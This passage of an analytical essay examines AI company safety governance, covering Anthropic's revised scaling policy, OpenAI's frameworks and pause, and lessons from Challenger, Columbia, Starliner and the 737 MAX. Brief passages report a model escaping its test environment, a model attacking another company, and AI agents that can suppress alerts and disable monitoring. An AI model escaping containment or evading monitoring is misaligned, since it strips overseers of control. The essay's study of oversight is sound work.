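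However, founder control does not reduce pressure from customers, rivals and suppliers. Founders who think the world needs their company to stay ahead may also rush, even if every shareholder tells them not to.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) accepts that the arrangement could protect long-term research, but objects that it concentrates decisions about safety and acceptable uses in a small group. Ordinary shareholders might sometimes want more caution than that group does. For example, a pension fund with shares in hundreds of companies would lose money if an Anthropic model helped criminals attack the banks and hospitals among them. The fund might reasonably vote for slower releases, but the founders could outvote it.

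Founder-controlled technology companies have done well for investors. Lichtenberg cites data showing that those listed since 1980 with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4. This may partly be because founders of the most promising companies can demand more votes. These returns don't measure safety, since a company can make its shareholders rich while harming everyone else.

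Founder control protects whatever the founders want. Zuckerberg and Musk have it too, and neither faces a trust that elects most of the board. Anthropic's founders may well be more cautious, but they would keep their votes even if they stopped caring about safety. Outside shareholders couldn't outvote them, and the trust would have to resist people who may be able to overrule it with their employees' help. The trust's position would improve once enough founders had left, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic at that point. By then, the trustees who choose the board may be people today's trustees have never met.

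## Safety commitments a company can rewrite

If a company has already promised not to release a model without certain safeguards, a gatekeeper only has to show that the safeguards are missing, rather than persuade the founders that waiting is worth the lost revenue. This helps only if the company can't drop the promise when it becomes inconvenient.

### What makes a promise binding

A commitment is binding if breaking it remains costly even when the company has a strong reason to break it. In the hypothetical release decision, the company gained $150 million by skipping the extra tests, or $550 million if a rival was ready to take its customers. Suppose it had publicly promised to run the tests and would lose $300 million in trust by breaking that promise. That loss would be enough to make it keep the promise if it had no rival, but not if a rival was ready to take its customers.

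Much of what companies write about safety is weaker than this. Some statements are forecasts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of one weapons risk that "we expect to continuously meet the criteria" for protection. If that forecast turns out to be wrong, Anthropic will not have broken a commitment. Other statements describe intentions. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely. He may mean it, but nobody could hold him to it.

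A safety commitment that a company can rewrite is still stronger than a stated intention, because the company has to follow it or openly change it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, can propose changes to it. The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has to publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning.

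Anthropic can weaken its safety policy without any outsider's agreement, but it can't change what it owes under its cloud contracts unless its suppliers agree. Its most binding commitments therefore put pressure on it to grow.

Companies do need to be able to correct bad rules. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality. One compromise would be to require 90 days' notice before any weakening took effect. The company could still fix its mistakes, but it couldn't relax a rule for a model it wanted to release next week.

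### From a duty to pause to a freedom to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic wrote, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer, that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. In October 2024 Anthropic restated this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

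The promise always had an exception. A footnote in the 2024 and 2025 versions allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections and so put the world at serious risk.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from a stricter list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic also sets goals for its own safety work in a public roadmap, but these are "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

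Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, depending on what competitors do. These promises cover "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If every relevant competitor can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

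Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when commercial pressure is strongest and when teams in the racing model cut safety the most.

The new version did add one useful check. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models are just as risky, both the board and the trust must approve its risk report, which gives the trustees a veto they otherwise lack. But managers write the report, and they could presumably avoid the vote by relying on a different argument.

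By December Anthropic had issued four more versions, the latest in July. Anthropic says the April update to version 3.1 made clear that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Version 3.2, later that month, let the trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. The trustees can now get better information, but the company, which previously had a duty to pause, can now choose whether to do so.

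### Is it worse to pause alone?

Anthropic blamed the change on "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. In the policy, it argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In June, it added that a credible slowdown would require several leading labs in several countries to stop together and check on one another, Quartz (2026) reports.

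This argument can be right, depending on how dangerous the rival is and how far the company falls behind. Suppose a careful company has a 60% chance of leading the field if it doesn't pause, and the chance of a catastrophe is 2% if it leads and 6% if its rival leads. A long pause would reduce the 2% risk to 1%, but also cut the company's chance of leading to 30%.

| | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
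| Company continues | 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 6% = 3.6% |
| Company pauses alone | 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 6% = 4.5% |

In this case, pausing makes the world less safe. Pausing would be safer if the rival's risk were below 3% rather than 6%, or if the company could make the same improvements in a shorter pause and keep at least a 48% chance of leading. The argument against pausing is therefore much stronger for a one-year pause than for a six-week one.

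The company also has to estimate how careless its rival is. If two equally safe companies each thought the other was careless, this calculation could lead both to refuse to pause.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider every lab's safety promises worthless. In Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that by stalling regulation for years, AI companies helped create the race they now complain about. He says the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to make their voluntary promises law.

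In Anthropic's defence, it withdrew the promise openly and before it had to break it. The company says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than keeping it on paper and ignoring it. But a promise to pause matters mainly when a company has competitors, and Anthropic knew in 2023 that it would have them.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

The Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025 allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge that it is relaxing its safeguards, and judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI reasons, much as Anthropic does, that one company's safeguards prevent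 less harm once a dangerous ability is widely available.

These conditions stop OpenAI from copying the least careful company in the market, but they don't stop a gradual decline. If a rival drops from ten safeguards to five, OpenAI could drop to six. A third company with a similar clause could then compare itself with OpenAI.

OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* has no such exception. This narrower document, written to meet legal requirements, covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. If the risk remaining after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has added more safeguards.

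This rule is firmer than anything left in Anthropic's policy, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. OpenAI also calls most of its criteria for loss of control "exploratory", so the rule is vaguest on the danger that worries many researchers most.

| Policy | If safeguards are not ready | If a rival is less careful | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before February 2026 | Do not train or deploy | May lower safeguards if the rival creates a serious risk | Board approves after consulting the trust |
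| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Delay only if clearly ahead, or if all rivals are careful | No duty to delay | The same; published by the day it takes effect |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Do not deploy; at the highest risk level, protect the model during development too | May relax safeguards, but must stay more protective than the rival | OpenAI revises it |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Do not deploy | No exception | Legal staff oversee changes; the Safety and Security Committee sees material ones |

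OpenAI can wait up to 30 days after making a material change to its Frontier Governance Framework before publishing the change. Some laws penalise a company for breaking its published framework, but the company can reduce its risk of a penalty by amending the framework first.

### Astra and the critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It requires safeguards during a model's development (Yang, *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*).

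OpenAI stopped some of Astra's training. On 18 August it said it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Liu (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that some of this work had resumed, but the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, five weeks after the first warning.

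OpenAI seems to have done what its framework broadly required. It treated the possibility that it had crossed a threshold as a reason to add protections during development. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that some of these protections went beyond the framework and that the company would revise it.

It is less clear that the framework caused the pause. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, links the pause to the model that escaped its test environment in July. An accident that embarrassing might have slowed OpenAI without any written policy. Outsiders also can't check whether the safeguards were good enough when Astra launched. Liu mentions readers who suspected that safety could become an excuse for training runs that had gone badly.

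### Anthropic meets its own threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research requires the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies can be sued for misleading investors, which may be why the news appeared first in a securities filing.

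Anthropic had some room to decide when it crossed the threshold. Its public August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the private version, calculated that the figures in it implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

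Under the old promise, Anthropic would have had to stop training more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards for this threshold. Under the new policy, it plans measures including ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development and testing its models more systematically for hidden goals, but nothing in the version 3.0 plan requires it to slow down. It had launched the security projects by April.

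On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to January, and would wait longer if its progress on security and alignment was unsatisfactory. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Anthropic is moving more than 100 people from building models to safety work, on top of the dozens it moved earlier.

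Amodei also wants Congress to make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more caution its leaders would accept if competitors had to follow the same rule.

### What the companies gave up

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to follow its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

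Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case of its commitments costing it business. The company had won a defence contract in July 2025, and its model Claude became the first frontier model authorised for classified American networks, according to Fudan University. It then lost federal business because it kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Refusing also brought some benefits, as Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days, Atlas Daily reports. But its leaders could hardly have counted on that, and the business customers they risked losing were worth far more than app users.

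In spring 2026, Anthropic also limited access to its new model Claude Mythos to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding security holes. Anthropic's policy didn't require this, since the four thresholds in version 3.0 cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic gave up sales to the public but could still sell to large organisations that pay well.

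OpenAI slowed its training at a bad time for its business. In the second quarter, its revenue grew 18% to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some shareholders were also disappointed that it was falling behind Anthropic. Liu reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. However, Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, so the company protected its immediate sales but put its future position at some risk.

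Anthropic's delay may turn out to be the most expensive. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Rumours of a breakthrough in codebreaking had spread over the weekend, so the delay may not explain the rise. Still, if an executive tells a gatekeeper that the market will never tolerate a delay, the gatekeeper can cite this one as a counterexample.

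### Structure or preference?

If governance structures had caused these slowdowns, a mission guardian would presumably have ordered them, or at least threatened to. There seems to be no public evidence that the trust or OpenAI's safety committee did either, and Altman and Amodei announced the slowdowns as their own decisions.

Governance structure alone is also a poor explanation for Anthropic's decisions in February. That month, the same leaders, under the same trust, gave up the promise to pause but kept the limits on military use. They may have thought that pausing would do no good unless other companies paused too, but that refusing to help with mass surveillance was right whatever other companies did.

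Structure could still matter indirectly. Anthropic announced its delay ten days after it completed its stock market listing, when the founders' votes already protected them from angry shareholders. But this protection allows leaders to be cautious without requiring it. Founders who care about safety are also more likely to set up a trust, so a cautious company with an unusual structure doesn't prove that the structure made it cautious.

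*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to see whether companies with different legal forms behave differently. Lévesque concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any conflict in favour of their financial interests. The main reason is that AI needs so much capital. Even with $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion.

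OpenAI's history gives some support to the idea that legal form matters less than it seems. In 2022, when a nonprofit controlled the business and capped investors' profits, OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling the board. In 2026, as a public benefit corporation without that cap, it slowed its training and withheld a model. OpenAI was more cautious under the more commercial form, probably because its models had become more dangerous and one of them had just attacked another company. Google doesn't fit a simple pattern either. The day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited AI that improves itself for the progress of its latest Gemini model. The contrast could reflect Google's legal form, its leaders' views or the lack of an accident like OpenAI's.

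Lévesque's conclusion is too strong if it means that commercial pressure always prevails. Anthropic gave up a government customer, and OpenAI slowed down while its investors were asking for faster growth. Both companies may have been protecting their reputations, and so their long-term profits, but no evidence could count against the conclusion if every costly decision is treated as an investment.

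The evidence better supports a narrower version of the claim, that these companies have accepted losses they could survive, such as one customer or six weeks. But the promise Anthropic withdrew could have required the company to stop until its safeguards were ready, while its competitors continued.

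## Engineers who warn and managers who decide: spaceflight and aircraft

AI companies haven't existed long enough to show what happens when a gatekeeper's refusal would be very expensive. Spaceflight and aircraft manufacture have longer histories, and after their worst accidents, official investigators questioned both the people who had given warnings and the people who had overruled them. NASA, the US space agency, has no shareholders, but launch schedules, tight budgets and impatient politicians also put pressure on its managers to avoid delays.

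### The night before Challenger's launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. People involved described the evening before the launch in testimony printed in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

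At about 2:30 p.m., Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature would fall well below freezing overnight. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to close a gap. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had blown past the first seal on that flight. At 8:45 p.m. the engineers presented their charts to NASA in a conference call, and Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

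Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, backed Lund's recommendation. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

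Kilminster then asked for five minutes to talk privately with Thiokol's staff, and they talked for about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they could see that nobody was listening. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without the engineers, and Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke.

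Hardy's promise had effectively given a veto to Thiokol's managers rather than its engineers. The commission concluded that the managers reversed their advice at Marshall's urging, "in order to accommodate a major customer".

Normally, Thiokol had to convince NASA that the boosters were ready. Lund testified that on that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers couldn't. The burden of proof can decide the outcome when the evidence is mixed, as it was here. Someone on the call had pointed out that soot had also blown past a seal on a flight at 75°F.

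The engineers had better evidence than they presented, though they had only about six hours to prepare. By the commission's count, O-rings had shown heat damage on all three launches below 61°F but on only four of the 21 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the three coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage was about 2% (7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22). That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the commission could choose the 61°F cutoff after seeing the data, but the full launch record is still much more persuasive than a comparison of two flights.

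Mulloy considered the argument settled at his own level, and NASA's most senior launch officials never heard about it. Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, and Gene Thomas, the launch director, both testified that they did not know of Thiokol's objections before the launch. They also did not know that Mulloy had waived a launch restriction on the joint for six flights in a row. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known the temperature information.

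### Had everyone got used to the danger?

In a book published ten years after the Challenger disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that engineers as well as managers had gradually come to accept a dangerous fault as normal. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Her book, the subject of Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, disputed the simple reading that managers overruled engineers.

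The boosters' designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings at all. When it did, engineers studied the damage, decided there was still a margin of safety and approved the next flight. When they later found worse damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, and no single step looked reckless.

Much of the Rogers Commission's evidence supports Vaughan. Mulloy's project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so his superiors received no anomaly reports about it. Even Boisjoly's charts that evening included reasons to keep flying in normal weather, and he testified that those reasons had reassured him. The commission wrote that managers first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

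Mulloy's 24 successful flights were also weaker evidence than they seemed. If the joint had a 1 in 25 chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, 24 successes in a row would still happen about 38% of the time.

Vaughan's account explains why the shuttle was still flying with that joint better than it explains why Lund changed his mind in half an hour. Mason said that in the private discussion they considered a reassuring test, in which an O-ring with a large piece cut out had still sealed. But the test did not persuade Boisjoly or Thompson, and Lund himself described the pressure to prove that the motor would fail.

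The two readings suggest different remedies. A veto for Thiokol's engineers would probably have stopped this launch, but not the earlier flights, because the engineers had accepted the risk too. Stopping those would have required limits written in advance and someone outside the project to decide which surprises were serious. OpenAI may have had a similar problem when its incident responders let a suspicious evaluation continue before the attack on Hugging Face.

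### A safety office without independence

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing seven more astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to regard these strikes as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests.

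After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission told NASA to create a safety office independent of the programmes it checked, and NASA set one up in 1986. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the office's head lacked direct authority over safety work across the agency, and that safety staff elsewhere still depended on the programmes for money. Government auditors had warned in 1990 that safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their funds from activities they were supposed to oversee, and NASA had not fixed this by 2003.

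NASA also handed much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor in 1996. The agency gave up tens of thousands of government inspection points and lost many of its own experts, so it relied more on the contractor to find problems. In 2002 a task force warned that NASA had no truly independent safety body that could halt a critical part of a mission. The task force proposed giving such a body one of three "keys" to every launch, with NASA and the contractor holding the others.

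NASA told the accident board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the board found that safety staff had been largely silent about the foam. Giving employees the right to object achieves little if they lack the confidence to use it.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's main remedy was an independent technical authority. Under the old system, a manager responsible for launching on time could waive a technical requirement that stood in the way. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as quoted at the time by the journalist Graham Warwick. The board wanted engineers outside the shuttle programme to set the requirements and be the only people who could waive them. These engineers would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each shuttle was ready to fly. NASA headquarters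 would fund them directly, and they would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

An authority of this kind could have helped under either reading of Challenger. It could have refused a waiver when managers wanted to launch, and classified O-ring damage as an anomaly after the project's own engineers stopped doing so.

According to BTW Media, NASA created independent engineering capacity and resumed flights in July 2005, after meeting the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations it was supposed to complete before flying again. That flight also shed a large piece of foam, and NASA paused flights again to redesign the tank. NASA had at first given individual engineers authority over particular technical areas, but in 2006 it moved that authority to the engineering management of its centres. It now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, who can take a disagreement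 with a programme as far as the head of the agency.

### Starliner tests the reform

In June 2024, two astronauts flew to the International Space Station in Boeing's new Starliner capsule for a mission planned for one to two weeks. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and the capsule temporarily lost full control before it docked. NASA and Boeing spent the summer arguing about whether the crew could safely return in it. NASA sent it back empty, and the astronauts returned the following March in a capsule made by SpaceX. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that another thruster failed during the empty descent, leaving one thruster whose loss would have killed a crew.

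Official accounts disagree about how NASA treated its technical authorities. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) says they had "an appropriate voice" and that NASA demanded proof that the Starliner crew's return would be safe. The panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, had followed the decision closely. But NASA's own investigators later interviewed 66 people and found that the technical authorities felt undervalued or ignored. Roberto's *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (2026) quotes their finding that further analysis before the crew's return had required "governance intervention".

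The Space Review reports that some people felt NASA had to show the Starliner capsule was unsafe, rather than Boeing having to prove it was safe. Lund described the same reversal in 1986. Witnesses told investigators that people yelled in meetings and berated safety engineers while microphones were muted, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026).

Both accounts may be accurate. The panel saw formal reviews and a good final decision, while the investigators heard from the people who had argued over it for weeks. Outside observers can miss this kind of pressure. The same panel had also been too reassuring before Columbia, concluding in 1996 that NASA's plans to streamline the shuttle programme had not created unacceptable risks.

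For 41 of the 60 months before the flight, Starliner was supposed to launch within six months. Investigators blamed this schedule pressure for fatigue, lost trust and limits on work to reduce risk, according to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026). An AI company that releases a model every few months is also always close to its next launch.

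NASA admitted in February 2026 that wanting two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. But having a second company also made it easier to refuse Boeing, because SpaceX could bring the astronauts home and the technical authorities did not have to choose between a risky capsule and no way back. OpenAI had a similar fallback when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

NASA did not at first declare Boeing's Starliner test flight a mishap, although the cost was more than 100 times the $2 million threshold for its most serious category. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, attributed this to concern for the programme's reputation. Wattles reports in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'* that NASA also initially let the programme investigate itself. Charlie Precourt, a member of the safety panel, said in Gizmodo's *Safety Panel Calls NASA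 Out for Downplaying the Boeing Starliner Mess* that without a declaration it was unclear for too long who owned the risk and who could decide. An automatic trigger for declaring a mishap would have helped. AI companies would benefit from one too, since they currently have wide discretion over which failures to call incidents.

In its next annual report, the panel said that technical authorities need consistent standards, enough resources, lasting support from leaders, and independence from cost and schedule, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). More than 20 years after Columbia, the panel still worried that staff losses and uncertain budgets would weaken NASA's oversight. But NASA has not rushed Starliner back into service. In June 2026 it still had not set a date for an uncrewed flight, which could be up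 to a year away, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

Boeing's airliner business resembles an AI company more than NASA does, because it has shareholders and a powerful rival. In December 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. The following summer American Airlines, which had been buying only from Boeing, ordered 260 A320-family aircraft. Boeing soon decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 rather than design a new aircraft, and called the result the 737 MAX.

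The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. On two flights, faulty readings caused it to push the nose down repeatedly. Both planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new American aircraft but does not have enough staff to check every part itself. Under delegated certification, it authorises the manufacturer's employees to examine and approve designs on its behalf. These employees, now called unit members, understand the aircraft well and have some of the regulator's legal authority, but the manufacturer pays them.

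The House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in September 2020 that competition with Airbus had put heavy pressure on Boeing's costs and schedules. The company had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA made pilots train for the MAX in a simulator, which gave Boeing a reason to play down the new software.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. The committee also found cases in which employees authorised to represent the FAA knew of problems but did not report them to the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

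The FAA was slow to use its power to ground the MAX. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it three days after the second crash, after many other countries had.

In 2020 Congress made it illegal for a manufacturer to interfere with unit members and gave the FAA a say in their appointment. An expert panel convened by the FAA reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted over 250 interviews. In February 2024 it reported that interviewees, including unit members, doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect people from retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the unit to reduce interference, but the panel found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and furlough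 rankings.

A month before that report, a panel covering an unused exit had blown off a nearly new MAX in flight. The FAA limited Boeing's MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA, and in October it raised the production limit to 42. Alternating weeks lets the FAA compare Boeing's work with its own, which is easier when a company makes dozens of nearly identical aircraft than when it releases a few very different AI models.

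### When directors don't ask about safety

After the crashes, Boeing's shareholders sued its directors in Delaware for failing to monitor safety. The legal standard, which comes from the 1996 *Caremark* case, is hard to meet. Shareholders must show that directors made no good-faith attempt to set up a way to learn about the company's main risks, or that they had one but consciously ignored its warnings.

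In September 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery let the shareholders' claim against Boeing's directors proceed on both grounds. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, and that managers had no procedure for bringing safety problems to the board. They also alleged that directors ignored the warning from the first crash. At that stage the judge had to assume that these allegations were true. The parties settled before trial for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing.

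The ruling limits how far the business judgment rule protects directors, because a board that never considers safety has made no judgment to protect. An AI company's directors would be taking a legal risk if they learned about major launches from Twitter, as OpenAI's board did in 2022. But directors can probably meet the standard by creating a committee, reading its reports and acting on obvious warnings. Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company rather than to the people an accident harmed.

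### Scoring the gatekeepers

The table scores the gatekeepers in each case on the five conditions of independence.

| Condition | Challenger: Thiokol's engineers | Columbia: NASA's safety offices | Starliner: technical authorities | 737 MAX: Boeing's unit members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Partly: good data, little time to analyse it | Weak: relied heavily on the contractor | Partly: NASA's hands-off contract left gaps | Partly: knew the aircraft, but did not always tell the FAA |
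| Power to stop | No: managers held the veto | No | Partly: could appeal to senior leaders | Yes on paper: could withhold approval |
| Own staff and money | No | No: programmes funded much of their work | Partly: separate from the programme, but stretched | No: Boeing paid them |
| Protection from removal by those checked | No | Weak | Partly: no known dismissals, but some abuse | Weak: managers could affect pay and furloughs |
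| Duty to answer to someone else | No: reported to company managers | Partly: had a headquarters office, but with little authority | Yes: to NASA's leaders | Yes on paper: to the FAA |

The technical authorities score best overall, and theirs is the only case here in which the cautious side won before anyone died. This fits the argument for independence, although having the SpaceX capsule available may have mattered just as much. Boeing's unit members had more formal power than Thiokol's engineers, but those who approved the MAX still depended on the company they were checking.

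These cases probably make the systems look worse than they are, because official inquiries study failures. American airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash, while manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work. So delegated certification can coexist with a very good safety record, at least when it is supported by published standards, experienced pilots and independent accident investigators.

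### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Aircraft engineers know most of the ways an aircraft can fail. They can bend a wing until it breaks and compare the result with a published standard. AI companies don't have comparable standards for many of the dangers that worry them, such as loss of control. Thiokol's engineers could point to 53°F as the lowest temperature they had experience with. A gatekeeper at an AI company may not be able to name a similar limit, so the burden of proof matters even more.

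Also unlike an O-ring, some AI agents can interfere with an inspection by suppressing alerts and disabling monitoring, so an AI company cannot always treat a lack of warnings as evidence of safety. Capabilities also change between models, so a good record with one model is weaker evidence about the next than a safe flight is about another flight of the same aircraft.

The FAA can ground an aircraft that it has certified against published rules. When the US government ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, it had no comparable safety standard to apply. Some people propose an aviation-style agency for AI, but such an agency would need reliable tests as well as the power to suspend models. Aviation developed its tests over many decades, partly by investigating crashes that killed hundreds of people at most. AI regulators may not be able to learn that way if a single accident could be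 far worse.

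## Who appoints and pays the checker: banks and auditors

Boeing paid the employees who certified the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf, but two crashes can't show how much that mattered. Researchers have studied whether a checker's independence changes outcomes or whether careful companies simply choose stronger checkers. They have done so at dozens of American banks and, in a randomised experiment, at hundreds of Indian factories.

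### Risk managers before the financial crisis

A bank's chief risk officer does a job similar to a safety gatekeeper's. Traders can earn bonuses year after year from a bet that rarely goes wrong, while the bank bears the loss when it does. The risk officer tries to find and limit such bets across the company. But a bank might appoint a risk officer only to satisfy regulators and leave the real power with its traders.

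Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined 72 listed bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks. Together these held 78% of American banking assets at the end of 2007. The Journal of Finance published the study in 2013. The researchers went through company filings from 1994 to 2009 and scored each company's risk management on six measures:

| Measure | Average across all companies and years |
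|---|---|
| Has a chief risk officer | 81% |
| The risk officer is an executive officer | 40% |
| The risk officer is among the five best-paid executives | 21% |
| Risk officer's pay, without shares, relative to the chief executive's total pay | 31% |
| An independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance | 31% |
| The risk committee meets more often than average | 44% |

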